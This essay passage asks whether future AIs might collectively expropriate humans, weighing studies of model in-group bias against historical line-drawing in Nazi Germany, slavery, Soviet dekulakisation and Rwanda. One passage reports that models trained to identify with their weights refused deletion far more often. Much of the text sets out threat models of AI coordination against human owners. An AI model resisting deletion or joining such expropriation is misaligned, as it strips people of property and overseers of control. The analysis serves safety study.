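Hanson has also accused people who worry about AI of treating AIs as an alien "other". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, reconstructs the accusation as follows:

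1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to murder, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless.
2. Neither belief is true.
3. The extra fear is therefore arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

Carlsmith doubts that the beliefs are false. Hanson expects developers to shape AIs to think and act roughly like humans so they fit into human jobs, and he expects the law to restrain AIs as it restrains people. Carlsmith replies that an AI could fit into the human economy without having human values, and that the law may not restrain AIs once they hold most of the hard power. Fear of someone different also isn't always prejudice. Bob's neighbours have good reason to keep him away from their babies if he likes to murder people.

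Even if Hanson is right, his accusation concerns how humans should see AIs, and Nora needs to know how AIs would see her. Humans could give up every prejudice against AIs without AIs doing the same for humans. Carlsmith also points out that ethics always involves drawing lines. People think they may own a laptop but not a slave, for example, and they need some difference between the two to justify this. AIs that had learned to argue this way from human writing would find many differences between themselves and humans if they looked for them.

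A reader of the essay thought it left out part of Hanson's view, that AIs won't unite. Clever people could unite and defeat everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as a team. The comparison is encouraging, although every AI can know that it is an AI, while no official line separates clever people from everyone else. Several groups of researchers have tested whether current models treat "AI" and "human" as two teams.

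### How current models treat AIs and humans

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five models write advertisements for 109 products, abstracts for 100 scientific papers and plot summaries for 250 films. The models then chose between each text and a human-written one about the same item. They chose GPT-4's version 89 percent of the time for products, 78 percent for papers and 70 percent for films. Human judges, who didn't know which text was which, chose it 36, 61 and 58 percent of the time.

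The study used only 13 human judges, and the difference disappeared for film summaries by the older GPT-3.5. The models also weren't told who had written what, so they were responding to style. A person could avoid this bias by paying for a chatbot to write her advertisement, a cost that Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". The tax might be unfair, but because anyone who paid it could avoid the bias, AIs trying to take property only from humans couldn't use the bias to single them out.

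*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of these choices to test whether models especially liked their own writing. They chose it about 2 percentage points more often than the quality of the writing and their general taste for AI prose would predict, a difference that could easily be chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points. By contrast, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports that models favour their own writing when they screen job applicants. Nora should hope that this second result is more typical, because models that each preferred their own prose would have less in common with one another.

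In other experiments, the models were told who the other participants were. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave twelve models questions from nine sets, along with the same wrong answer from each of seven other participants. The table shows how often the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one.

| Who gave the wrong answer | How often models adopted it |
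|---|---|
| Participants without a label | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Models from the same family | 16.4% |
| GPT models, a rival family | 6.9% |
| The model's own colour team | 16.4% |
| The other colour team | 4.2% |

The models trusted other AIs slightly more than unlabelled participants and humans slightly less, though the difference for humans was not statistically significant. They were much more suspicious of GPT models, and most suspicious of a team distinguished only by its colour. Soffer and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to defer to humans, or that the models assumed unlabelled participants were human. When the models reasoned before answering, most of the differences disappeared.

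Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, found something similar when models shared out points. They told 64 copies of GPT-4o mini to play pupils in a school and to choose among 13 ways of dividing points between two others. Option 7 was an even split, and lower numbers favoured the first pupil. When the first pupil belonged to the agent's own group and the second to a rival group of agents, the average choice was between 2.8 and 4.7, depending on the payoffs. When the agents were told that the rival group was entirely human, the average was between 6.7 and 7, which shows little or no favouritism. Wang and colleagues think the agents had learned a norm of treating humans fairly.

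Wang and colleagues' agents had nothing to gain or lose by being fair, which can change the result a great deal. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models into groups with arbitrary names and gave them ten points at a time to divide. The models that reacted to the names typically gave their own group about six more points than the other when they had to give all the points away, but only about two more when they could keep points for themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 split the points almost evenly in both cases.

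The agents responded more to what they had seen than to the group names. After ten rounds in which groups favoured their own members, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models increased their favouritism by roughly 3.5 to 8 points, and most models extended it to strangers with the same label. Chen also gave the agents false histories. Agents shared evenly when their own group had supposedly done so, and all fifteen models favoured the other group if their own had. Even GPT-6 Astra, which had ignored the names, responded strongly to an invented history of hostile groups.

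If AIs behave like this with real property, how they treat humans will depend more on what they see other AIs do to humans than on what they have in common with us. They could learn from years of ordinary trade to treat Nora as one more customer, but they could also learn that robbing her is acceptable after seeing other AIs accept a single robbery. This fits Hanson's advice to share institutions with machines much better than it fits the idea that descent makes AIs loyal.

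None of these experiments let a model take anything that a human owned. Agents' favouritism fell by about two thirds when they could keep a few imaginary points, so such games are a poor guide to what AIs would do with half the world's wealth. The games also measure what a model prefers, whereas expropriation depends on what AIs expect one another to do. A model that always splits points evenly might still join an expropriation if it expected all the other AIs to do so.

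### What an AI means by "I"

AIs sometimes describe themselves as members of a group. Soffer and colleagues mention a 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which the agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective". An experiment on self-description suggests that such names could affect what an AI protects, though they might have no effect on behavior.

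In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models, each on a different answer to what "I" refers to: its weights, the process now running, its whole family of models, its goal or its preferences. Each model learned from 1,200 short exchanges that expressed no wishes or values. Hao and Ho then asked each model whether it would approve various changes to itself.

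Models trained to identify with their weights refused to let anyone delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before the training. Those trained to identify with their family refused to let it end 27 points more often, but refused every other change 17 to 35 points less often.

A developer might use the same method to teach an AI that it is part of humanity. Hao and Ho note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published guidelines for their models leave open what the model's "I" refers to, so it could refer to humanity. But they didn't test teaching a model this, and an AI that protected humanity from extinction could still take its money. An AI that instead identified with all AIs might look after AIs better and humans worse.

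An AI that identified with its goal might regard a human who shared that goal as an insider and a rival AI as an outsider. Hao and Ho found that before training, the models almost never said that an identical copy was themselves. After they were trained to identify with their goal, they said so 80 percent of the time. If training on 1,200 exchanges can do this, an AI's sense of who belongs with it depends heavily on whoever trained it last and only loosely on its descent from human writing.

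### Relatives who rob relatives

Even an AI that sincerely thought of humans as family might take their property. The Bolsheviks who requisitioned grain took much of it from peasants who spoke their language and had grown up in the same church. American revolutionaries confiscated the estates of Loyalists who shared their ancestry, language and usually religion. In both cases, those who took the property found another way to divide a group that looked united from outside.

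Kinship can also be an excuse for taking property. Assadi cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm on hunter-gatherers, who expected a successful hunter to hand his kill over to the group. They ridiculed and shunned hunters who kept too much, and occasionally a gang ambushed and murdered one. The others felt entitled to the meat because the hunter was a member of their group, and an AI that considered Nora a relative might feel entitled to her savings for the same reason.

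On the other hand, even weak concern for humans could do much to protect them, because many AIs would share the proceeds while humans bore the whole loss. Suppose a hundred equally rich AIs vote on whether to take everything humans own. Each would gain one cent for every dollar humans lost. An AI that cared about a human's dollar 2 percent as much as its own would therefore vote against taking it.

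This works only if the AI cares more about humans than about other AIs. If it treats both as insiders and cares about them equally, it values the 99 cents that go to other AIs almost as much as the dollar that humans lose. Its own cent more than makes up the difference, so it still favours expropriation. Equal concern would protect Nora only if the AI also took into account that losing everything would hurt her more than a small bonus would help anyone else.

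### Drift across AI generations

Today's models may be as close to humans as AIs will ever be. Assadi expects it to be easy to give the first AIs good values, but thinks later AIs will drift from those values. Assadi told Filan that a model has no separate file of values that developers could pass on unchanged while improving everything else.

This could happen without any AI changing its mind. Suppose one AI in a hundred doesn't count humans as insiders, and AIs of this kind are slightly more profitable, so each gets 10 percent more copies per generation than each of the others. They would be in the majority after 49 generations, which is less than 25 years at two generations a year.

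Hanson argues that human values drift as well, so distant human descendants might be as alien as AIs. Carlsmith sees some truth in this, but concludes that if people expect their descendants' values to horrify them even after careful reflection, they have a reason to exert more control over the future, not to relax about AIs. Carlsmith also thinks that some changes in values are improvements. For example, Aristotle defended slavery but might have changed his mind if someone had explained what was wrong with it. Hanson doubts that such reasoning has driven most changes in values.

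A more important difference for Nora's savings is that human children may hope to inherit old people's property, which gives them a reason to respect it whatever their values. Being trained on human data doesn't make an AI anyone's heir, so it doesn't give the AI this reason.

Drift could still make descent matter in another way. If later AIs learned mainly from AI-generated text and exercises, old models would resemble humans more than new ones did. The new models might then group an old model that had learned from human writing with humans and expropriate it too. Nora's companion, as one of the old models, would have more reason to fear being expropriated after humans than an AI that had never learned from human writing, but probably less power to prevent the expropriation.

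## How past societies drew lines through mixed populations

Nora's companion would not be the first to be close to a line that someone more powerful had drawn. Governments have often taken property, labour or lives from a group whose members had married, traded and raised children with everyone else. Both sides of the argument about AIs and human property cite such cases. The cases can help answer the narrower question of whether being hard to delimit protected a group from expropriation.

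### Niemöller and the converts

Assadi illustrates borderline cases with the pastor Martin Niemöller, who turned against the Nazi regime when it began persecuting Christians with Jewish ancestors. Assadi thinks Niemöller concluded that the way to protect yourself is to avoid violating other people's rights.

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Martin Niemöller* describes how a pro-Nazi faction in the Protestant church tried in 1933 to bar people of Jewish descent from the clergy. Niemöller helped found a league of pastors that September to oppose this, but the league confined its criticism to church affairs. A month later he sent Hitler a telegram on the league's behalf, congratulating him on withdrawing Germany from the League of Nations. He opposed the racial laws only for the sake of converts, and at first he favoured a separate church even for them. In 1935 he was still preaching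 that whatever the Jews take up turns to poison.

Niemöller broke with the regime in January 1934, when he and two bishops met Hitler and it became clear that the secret police had tapped Niemöller's phone. He decided that the state was a dictatorship and that he would oppose it, while the two bishops signed a statement of unconditional loyalty. He wrote his famous lines after the war and, as the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum explains, was confessing that he had kept quiet while the regime persecuted people he disagreed with.

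The unclear line led Niemöller to defend some of the people the regime wanted to exclude, but only the borderline cases, not the people everyone agreed were Jews. An AI like him might protect Ruth and her uploaded copies from expropriation, but not her daughter.

### Counting grandparents

The Reich Citizenship Law of 15 September 1935 took political rights from Jews without defining who was a Jew. A decree supplied the definition 60 days later. *The Reich Citizenship Law* (1935), from German History in Documents and Images, reproduces both the law and the decree.

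| Jewish grandparents | Legal status |
|---|---|
| Three or four | Jew |
| Two | Jew if the person belonged to the Jewish religious community, had a Jewish spouse or was born of certain later unions with a Jew; otherwise of mixed ancestry |
| One | Of mixed ancestry |

The decree treated Jewishness as a matter of race, yet it counted a grandparent as fully Jewish if he or she had belonged to the Jewish religious community. Officials could look up that membership. The rule only had to give every clerk the same answer, even if it described ancestry poorly. Hitler could also exempt anyone he liked.

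A 1939 census counted 330,892 Jews under these rules and another 72,738 people in the next category, or more than one borderline person for every five Jews, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *First Racial Census Puts Reich Jews at 0.42% of Population*. The regime still settled the borderline group's legal status in only two months.

The line also varied with what the regime wanted to take. *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, 2021) explains that having a single Jewish grandparent was enough for many of the early measures against Jews to apply. The test was even stricter for hereditary farms, whose owners needed "Aryan" (in the regime's terms, non-Jewish) descent going back to 1800, according to a diplomatic report from November 1943 (EHRI, *Unknown author on "The Jewish Question in Germany" in 1943*).

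Nazi Germany classified firms with mixed ownership almost as easily as people with mixed ancestry. Under a decree of June 1938, reproduced in Mazal Library's *Third Regulation under the Reich Citizenship Law* (1938), an industrial firm was Jewish if its owner was. According to Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VI*, a company with many owners counted as Jewish if Jews held more than a quarter of the capital or more than half of the votes, or dominated the firm in practice. A similar rule would classify Nora's shipping firm as human, because her fund owns half of it, without anyone having to divide up the ships.

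The rule could also turn co-owners against each other. The same volume contains an argument that forcing the Petscheks, a Jewish family of coal-mine owners, to transfer their property to "Aryans" would benefit a company in which they held shares, along with its employees and other shareholders. Those shareholders presumably stood to lose business as long as the company counted as Jewish. Under a rule like this, Nora's AI co-owners would have a reason to get rid of her stake, even though her AI lenders would have a reason to defend it.

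Partners of mixed ancestry fared better at that stage. A firm with such a partner had to register only if that partner controlled it, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Reich Issues Regulations for Registration of Jewish Firms* (1938).

### The families in between

Gerhard Baader and Lotte Freiberger both grew up in Vienna with one Jewish parent. *“Privileged” under Nazi-Rule* (Raggam-Blesch, 2019) describes how differently the authorities treated them. Gerhard counted as mixed because his parents had baptised him. His family received ordinary rations, and he stayed at his high school until 1942. Lotte counted as a Jew because she belonged to the Jewish community. She lost her school place and had to wear a yellow star, and the SS came to deport her three times.

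Non-Jewish relatives lost property too. Gerhard's father, a Catholic, lost his teaching post because he was married to a Jewish woman, and then the family lost its flat. Lotte's father, who was Jewish, kept his textile business for a few months because two colleagues in the Nazi party intervened for him. Party members closed the business in the pogrom of November 1938, although his wife was not Jewish by descent.

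The Jewish partners in such marriages were much safer than other Jews, because the authorities generally deferred their deportation for as long as the marriage lasted. But there was no doubt about who was Jewish. Raggam-Blesch attributes the reprieve to disagreements within the party and concern that non-Jewish relatives would cause public unrest. Cecilia Baader, Gerhard's mother, survived because she was married to someone the regime did not want to provoke. This is closer to Mei's sister having a powerful ally than to an uncertain line between groups.

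The protection was also easy to lose. It usually ended at once if the non-Jewish spouse died or got a divorce, and the regime encouraged divorce. In a December 1938 order, Hermann Göring promised that a German wife who left her Jewish husband would be freed from all her disadvantages. *Translation of Document 069-PS* (Bormann and Goering, 1939) contains the order as set out for party officials. In January 1945 the security police ordered the deportation of Jewish spouses. About 1,600 people had left Germany on these transports by the end of February. Officials in Vienna cancelled their transports because the front was too close.

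Being close to the legal line also protected some property. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Reich Modifies Rule on Jews' Jewelry* reports that when the regime made Jews hand over their jewellery, it exempted mixed couples whose children did not count as Jewish, and childless Jewish wives of "Aryan" men. According to EHRI's diplomatic report, people of mixed ancestry could still run private businesses in 1943, but were often forced out of companies of any importance. They generally had to give up land even where no law required it, as did non-Jewish spouses of Jews.

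A few people gained exemption by submitting to terrible harm. *Persecution and Marginalization of So-Called "Mixed-bloods"*, from Key Documents of German-Jewish History, describes Friedrich Wilhelm Lübbert, a businessman in the "first degree" mixed category. The state police agreed to take no further measures against him after he was sterilised.

### Whether other Germans felt safe

Some people in Germany did fear that they would be persecuted next. In December 1938, a few weeks after the pogrom, a British correspondent in Berlin reported a rumour that the next campaigns would be against Catholics and the landed aristocracy. The dispatch, printed in the Otago Daily Times article *Savage Decrees* (1938), describes shame and growing resentment among ordinary Germans, but no attempt to stop the persecution.

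Big industrialists were afraid too, though for another reason. Hayes (2008), in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, quotes a memorandum of a meeting between coal and steel executives on 20 October 1938. Göring had threatened to seize whole sectors of business that did not meet the state's demands, and the memorandum's writer thought business had never been in such danger. The regime had already forced the sale of the aircraft maker Junkers in 1933 and all but confiscated heavy industry's iron-ore fields at Salzgitter in 1937.

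Hayes is arguing against *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* (Buchheim and Scherner 2006), which holds that the state generally respected private property and freedom of contract in industry. Hayes has the better evidence about what executives feared. But the threats concerned output, and executives could make themselves safer by producing what Göring wanted. Their fear gave them a reason to cooperate with the regime that was robbing and ruining Jewish owners, not to defend those owners.

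Huber and colleagues estimate what the persecution cost German business. Managers of Jewish origin held about 16 percent of senior positions in the 655 firms on the Berlin Stock Exchange in 1932, and almost none by 1938. The average share price of firms that had employed them fell by about 10 percent relative to other firms, and was still that much lower in 1943. The losses came to roughly 1.8 percent of Germany's annual output. A country's wealth is usually several times its annual output, so the lost fraction of wealth, *d* in the earlier calculation, would be well under 1 percent. Huber and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound because it leaves out smaller firms, junior staff, universities and hospitals.

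Firms that had not employed Jewish managers showed no statistically significant losses. The study mainly measures the cost of losing skilled people, but it also tracks firms that the public regarded as Jewish. Their share prices fell after 1935 and had recovered by 1943, once non-Jews had taken over all of them. Investors evidently trusted the new owners' title, even though it rested on robbery. Because the study compares firms with one another, it would miss a loss of confidence that hurt them all equally. Still, its results give no sign that expropriating Jews made other German firms noticeably less secure.

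"Aryan" owners did lose the right to leave their property to Jews. German courts voided such wills, even those older than the racial laws, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Aryans in Reich Barred from Making Bequests to Jews*. A Leipzig court overturned a woman's will that favoured a Jew, which benefited the "Aryan" heirs she had disinherited. AIs that wanted to leave their savings to a human friend might lose that right too, but few owners would go to war over it.

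### The children of enslaved mothers

Early Virginians had to invent the racial line that the commenter who raised American slavery took for granted. In the 1650s Elizabeth Key, the daughter of an English planter and an African woman, sued for her freedom in Virginia and won. In 1662 the colony's assembly noted doubts about whether children like her were slave or free, and gave every child the status of the mother, although English custom generally traced status through the father. The new rule ended the doubt and also meant that a slaveholder who fathered a child with a woman he owned would own the child.

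The rule that children inherited slavery from their mother held as the population became more mixed. Thomas Jefferson's children with Sally Hemings had seven European great-grandparents out of eight. A Virginia law of 1785 set the racial boundary at one quarter African ancestry, so they would have counted as white if they had been free, but they were slaves because their mother was. Slavery remained as profitable as ever while the share of American slaves whom census takers described as "mulatto" rose from just under 8 percent in 1850 to over 10 percent, or about 412,000 people, in 1860.

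Some people near the line escaped by passing as white. Two of the Hemings children left Jefferson's estate in 1822 and lived among white people from then on. In 1848 Ellen Craft, a light-skinned woman enslaved in Georgia, travelled to Philadelphia by train and steamer disguised as a sickly white planter. Her husband William could escape with her only by posing as her slave. People whom nobody would mistake for white gained nothing from others' ability to pass.

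Courts used presumptions to decide uncertain cases. In 1806, Virginia's highest court held that anyone who looked white was presumed free unless an owner proved otherwise, while anyone who looked African had to prove a right to freedom. A rule like this gives every doubtful case a default answer, so a society can live with such cases indefinitely.

Slavery also made free people less secure, and free black people suffered most. In 1841, kidnappers sold Solomon Northup, a free New Yorker, into slavery, and he remained enslaved for twelve years. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 denied accused runaways a jury and the right to testify. White people were occasionally at risk too. Salome Müller spent years as a slave in New Orleans until witnesses identified her as a lost German immigrant and Louisiana's supreme court freed her in 1845.

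In the 1850s opponents of slavery warned white workers that they could be enslaved next, and quoted Southern writers who thought slavery suited labourers of any colour. The warning may have won votes, though many Northerners were more worried about slaveholders' political power and who would get the western land. Slavery lasted for two centuries after the law of 1662, and it took a war to end it.

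### Who was a kulak?

The fear of being next did far more damage in the Soviet Union, where Stalin's government set out in 1929 to eliminate the kulaks, the supposedly rich peasants. A decree that May listed the signs of a kulak household, such as regularly hiring workers, owning a mill or renting out machinery. But a family might hire help for one harvest and not the next. Activists also called poor peasants who sided with the kulaks *podkulachniki*, or kulaks' henchmen, so even people who owned nothing could be targeted.

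In January 1930 the Soviet party leadership ordered the confiscation of kulak property, expecting this to affect 3 to 5 percent of peasant households. By March the Central Committee was complaining that officials in some districts had dispossessed as many as 15 percent, including middling and even poor peasants. The state deported about 1.8 million people in 1930 and 1931.

Some peasants tried to avoid being classified by selling their tools and moving to the towns before anyone could denounce them. Others slaughtered their animals, since owning a second cow could be used as evidence against them. Official counts recorded the country's loss of livestock.

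| Livestock (millions) | 1928 | 1933 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle | 70.5 | 38.4 | 46% |
| Pigs | 26.0 | 12.1 | 53% |
| Sheep and goats | 146.7 | 50.2 | 66% |
| Horses | 33.5 | 16.6 | 50% |

The famine of 1932 and 1933 explains some of this. But more than half of the eventual loss had already happened by 1930, when about 52 million cattle were left. The effect of the campaign against kulaks is harder to separate from that of collectivisation, which happened at the same time. Even a peasant who was sure nobody would call him a kulak expected to lose his cow to the collective farm, so he had a reason to eat it first. The table therefore shows what happens when nearly every owner feels unsafe, but not how much of the fear came from the vagueness of the word "kulak".

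The fear also produced resistance on a scale that Nazi Germany never saw. The political police recorded more than 13,000 mass disturbances in 1930. That March, Stalin blamed local officials for going too far, and peasants began to leave the collective farms. More than half of peasant households had joined by then, but only about a fifth were still members by late summer. Among these cases, this retreat is the best evidence that threatening too many people can make even a very powerful expropriator back down. But the government resumed the campaign within the year and eventually collectivised almost everyone.

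The earlier formula implies that no robber who cared about total wealth would accept losing half the country's livestock. But Stalin cared more about controlling the grain supply and breaking the peasants' independence, and he achieved both. AIs that mainly wanted control of land or energy might tolerate similar losses.

### Rwanda's identity cards

Before colonial rule, Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda shared a language and a religion and lived side by side. People associated Tutsi with cattle and power, and a family that gained or lost wealth could sometimes move from one group to the other. In the 1930s Belgian officials registered the population and issued identity cards with an ethnic label, and children inherited their father's label. Rwanda's governments kept the cards after independence. During the genocide of 1994, militiamen at roadblocks demanded identity cards and killed those labelled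 Tutsi. At least half a million people died in about a hundred days.

Rwanda's identity cards made some mixed families easy to sort, since the child of a Hutu father and a Tutsi mother was officially Hutu. But during the 1994 genocide, militiamen also killed Hutu who had no card and looked Tutsi to them, as well as Hutu who opposed the killing. Some Tutsi survived with false papers. Robert Kajuga, the national leader of the Interahamwe, the militia that did much of the killing, came from a Tutsi family that had acquired Hutu papers. His case is a reason for caution about counting on uploads to defend humans, because a powerful person near the line may lead the attack to prove which side he is on.

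Even with an official line between Hutu and Tutsi, people on both sides of it were killed. The economists Catherine André and Jean-Philippe Platteau had been studying a crowded, almost entirely Hutu district in the north-west, and found that around 5 percent of its people had died too, including owners of unusually large plots. Neighbours seem to have used the chaos to settle old disputes over land. This supports Assadi's claim that attacking one group can make everyone's property less secure. But the insecurity came from the collapse of order, not from doubt about who was Tutsi.

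### When an unclear line helped

Blurred boundaries did not protect any of these groups. The cases differ in what happened to people near the line and in how far the harm spread.

| Case | Dividing line | People near the line | Property outside the target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | Grandparents' religion | Many kept their lives and some property, with fewer rights each year | Mostly secure, except for relatives |
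| American slavery | Mother's status | Slaves, unless they could pass or prove their freedom | Secure for white people, insecure for free black people |
| Soviet kulaks | Wealth and behaviour | Many lost everything | Insecure for nearly all peasants |
| Rwanda | Father's group, on a card | Some survived through papers, others died on sight | Insecure during the killing |

Three of the four governments settled disputes about membership by tying it to something an official could check, such as a mother's status or a card. An ordinary white farmer in Virginia knew that his mother had been free, and no change in his fortunes could alter that, whereas a Russian peasant could become a kulak by having a good year. The harm spread furthest in Russia, where membership depended on things that change, even though the peasants were not an especially mixed population. Ancestry in Germany and Virginia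 was much more mixed, yet most people there could still be confident that they belonged to the safe group.

Unclear lines sometimes protected individuals close to them, usually because those individuals had relatives on the other side or could pass as members of the other group, but they did little for people further away. Lotte Freiberger's aunt and cousin had no non-Jewish parent or husband living with them, and the authorities deported them to the Łódź ghetto in 1941.

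These comparisons may make unclear lines look less protective than they are, because they include only societies where expropriation took place. Suppose expropriation occurs in 10 of a hundred mixed societies and 40 of a hundred sharply divided ones. Mixing would then have prevented three quarters of the expropriations that would otherwise have occurred in the mixed societies. But somebody who studied only the 50 expropriations would find ten in which mixing had failed and none in which it had worked. If officials dropped a plan because they couldn't agree on whose property to take, historians would have no decree to study. The four cases therefore show that an unclear line doesn't always prevent expropriation, but they can't show how often it does.

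AIs may also have different motives. Assadi attributes the Holocaust to irrational ideology, which is not what people usually fear from AIs. He also mentions an account in which the perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide had threatened it as a deterrent and carried it out to stay credible. AIs that only wanted property might be quicker than the Nazis to stop when continuing was no longer profitable, and they would have less reason to pursue people who owned little.

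A government also enforced each of the four lines. Göring could settle a wife's status in one sentence because thousands of officials would obey him. Assadi's argument assumes many AIs with none in command, so they would have to agree on doubtful cases without anyone to impose a decision. This is an advantage for humans, as long as the AIs don't set up a common authority or adopt a rule that human officials wrote for them.

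The gap in ability between humans and AIs is the largest difference from these past cases, and it mostly makes humans less safe. German firms suffered when they dismissed Jewish managers because those managers were better educated and better connected than their replacements. Slaveholders needed the labour of the people they owned, and Stalin needed peasants to grow grain, so both had some reason to keep their victims alive. AIs that had already taken over all the work would not lose needed skills or labour by robbing humans. Similar ability also made the mixed families possible. Cecilia and Oskar Baader met as students at the University of Vienna, and he kept protecting her even after he lost his career because of their marriage. A human would find it much harder to form such a bond with an AI that thinks thousands of times faster.

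## Whether AIs could draw a different or sharper line

Even without a government to direct them, AIs could rob humans if they all accepted the same line between whom to rob and whom to spare. They might spare everyone whose status is in doubt, or agree on a cut-off and keep to it. They might also sort everyone by usefulness or trustworthiness instead of by whether they are human. Under any of these rules, it would matter much less that nobody can say whether Ruth and Mei are human.

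### Robbing only the clearest cases

Suppose AIs announce that they will take the property of every living human without a brain implant, and nobody else's. Nora would lose everything, and so would Mei's sister and Ruth's daughter. Ruth, her copies and Mei would keep what they have, and the AIs would not have to decide whether any of them is human.

The exemption has an unclear edge of its own. AIs might disagree about a man with electrodes in his brain for Parkinson's disease, or about Victor, who has no implant but lets an assistant run his life. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, because the boundary between clear and doubtful cases is itself unclear. It gives humans little protection, since AIs could exempt the doubtful cases and still expropriate almost everyone else. Sparing all of the roughly 244,000 people who have had deep brain stimulation would exempt about one human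 in 33,000. AIs would also have no reason to fear being misjudged at this edge, because all the doubtful cases are humans.

If AIs spared uploads and humans with implants, other humans would try to qualify, which would leave the AIs less to take. The AIs could prevent this by exempting only people who had been uploaded or received implants before the expropriation was announced. People who saw it coming could still convert in time, but they might be reluctant to have brain surgery without knowing whether the expropriation would happen.

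Mei worries instead that once the AIs had robbed everyone else, hybrids and uploads would be the most human of those with anything left to take. Whether the AIs would have any reason to keep their promise depends on how much power the hybrids and uploads have. A model of coalitions further on makes this clearer.

### Agreeing on a cut-off

AIs could instead pick a rule such as "someone is human if and only if living cells do more than half of their thinking". The rule would be arbitrary, but it would work if every AI expected the others to follow it.

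People are good at coordinating on a victim. In *How to choose your victim* (Abbink and Doğan, 2019), players in small groups each nominated one other player or nobody. If everyone else nominated the same player, that player lost their earnings and the rest gained. Groups that played repeatedly often settled on a victim, even for modest gains, and higher gains made this more likely. A difference in colour or earnings was enough for them to agree on whom to pick, and being richer singled a player out as effectively as being poorer. Players were also less likely to pick someone of their own colour.

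These groups still found victims even though they needed unanimity, which is much harder to reach than a majority. Abbink and Doğan found no evidence that players joined in because they feared becoming the victim themselves. In a follow-up experiment (see *mobbing game*), letting players talk reduced the number of nominations but did not significantly change how often groups succeeded. Paying groups more for hitting the same victim repeatedly increased both nominations and the success rate.

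That last result is bad news for Nora, because robbers also gain from sticking to one target in outgroup expropriation. But the players had no factories, loans or savings that depended on trust. So although the games are good evidence that a group can find a victim without a natural line to guide it, they are poor evidence about whether owners would risk a whole economy to do so.

Caselli and Coleman ask why winning groups don't exclude people by height. They answer that heights bunch around an average, so any cut-off that leaves enough people to rob has many people close to it, and imperfect measurement puts many of them on the wrong side. For example, if men average 175 centimetres with a standard deviation of 7, about 11 percent are within a centimetre of a cut-off at the average. A cut-off at 189 centimetres would have only about 1.5 percent of men that close to it, but only about 2 percent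 are taller, so there would be few people to rob.

AIs could put the cut-off almost anywhere between humans and AIs and make few mistakes, because almost nothing lies between the two groups today. Billions of humans have no AI parts, and AIs have no brain cells. Even ten million uploads and hybrids would amount to only one for every 800 humans.

The AIs might still disagree about where to draw the line. An AI that employs five hundred of Ruth's copies would want to define humans as beings with living cells, which would exempt the copies. A rival that competes with the copies for chips would want to define humans by origin, so that it could take the copies' chips. Both AIs would gain under either definition, so the dispute would prevent the expropriation only if they cared more about the copies than about everything else they could take. If borderline beings own 0.1 percent of all wealth and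 other humans own 5 percent, one of the AIs will probably give way, but neither may want to if borderline beings own most of the property at stake.

### Robbing whoever is no longer useful

AIs could draw the line by usefulness, regardless of what anyone is made of. Filan proposed this in reply to Assadi's three grades of AI. As long as the weakest grade, the A models, still does useful work, the stronger B and C models gain by letting it keep its property. Humans in this scenario do no useful work, so the obvious place to draw the line is between them and the A models.

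Assadi replies that the A models expect to become obsolete too, so they would be helping to establish a rule that others could later use against them. The rule resembles the Bolshevik slogan "He who does not work, neither shall he eat", which would harm anyone who expects to stop working.

If AIs drew the line at usefulness, many of them would expect to end up on the wrong side of it once they stopped working. Humans should therefore hope that AIs choose that line. This is a better reply than the argument from unclear lines because it works even if everyone can easily tell humans from AIs.

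An AI has less to fear from obsolescence if it can spend its money beforehand. Assadi imagines an AI that wants only paperclips and buys them with its wages instead of rebelling. If it spends all its wages each month, it has no savings to lose when its job disappears, though it might still worry that its paperclips will be stolen. An AI has much more to fear if its plans need money long after it stops earning.

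Filan could also imagine progress ending once AIs had made every improvement that a given amount of matter allows, after which the best models would never become obsolete. Assadi thought the economy might keep changing even then. Much of the last century's growth came from things like better ways to run large companies, and tastes change for no deep reason. When Assadi was twelve, children collected animal-shaped rubber bracelets, which other fads later replaced. The AI that is best at making one fad may not be best at making the next.

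A change in fashion threatens an AI less than a better model does, because an AI that loses one job to fashion can look for another. But it can also affect AIs that better models would not displace. If even the strongest models could expect occasional years without work, they would have some reason to dislike a rule that takes the savings of the idle. They could, however, exempt short spells of idleness, which would help them but not Nora.

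Assadi also wondered whether AIs might want to retire. Filan pointed out that a company building an AI to do work wouldn't want it to have that wish. Assadi replied that an AI hoping to enjoy its wealth later might work harder, as some start-up founders do, but called the idea speculative and didn't want the argument to depend on it.

### Sorting by skill at coordination

AIs could also protect only those who can take part in their most advanced forms of cooperation. The leap beyond language that Filan and Assadi imagined would let them draw the line there.

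Filan thought some leap of this kind was likely. Humans were the first species to build a technological civilisation, which suggests that they are about as clever as a species must be to build one. It would be a strange coincidence if they had already found every major way to coordinate. Assadi replied that humans might have become cleverer than civilisation required, for instance by evolving to aim projectiles, before some other change made it possible.

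If Filan is right that there are several leaps to come, AIs that have made one leap could exclude humans for having missed it, but they would know that later AIs might make another and exclude them. The line would run between AIs as well as between AIs and humans, and it would move with each leap. Filan accepted this, but saw that the deterrent fails after the last leap, because the AIs that had made it would have no successors to fear. Humans would then have to rely on those AIs not wanting to provoke a strike by the others.

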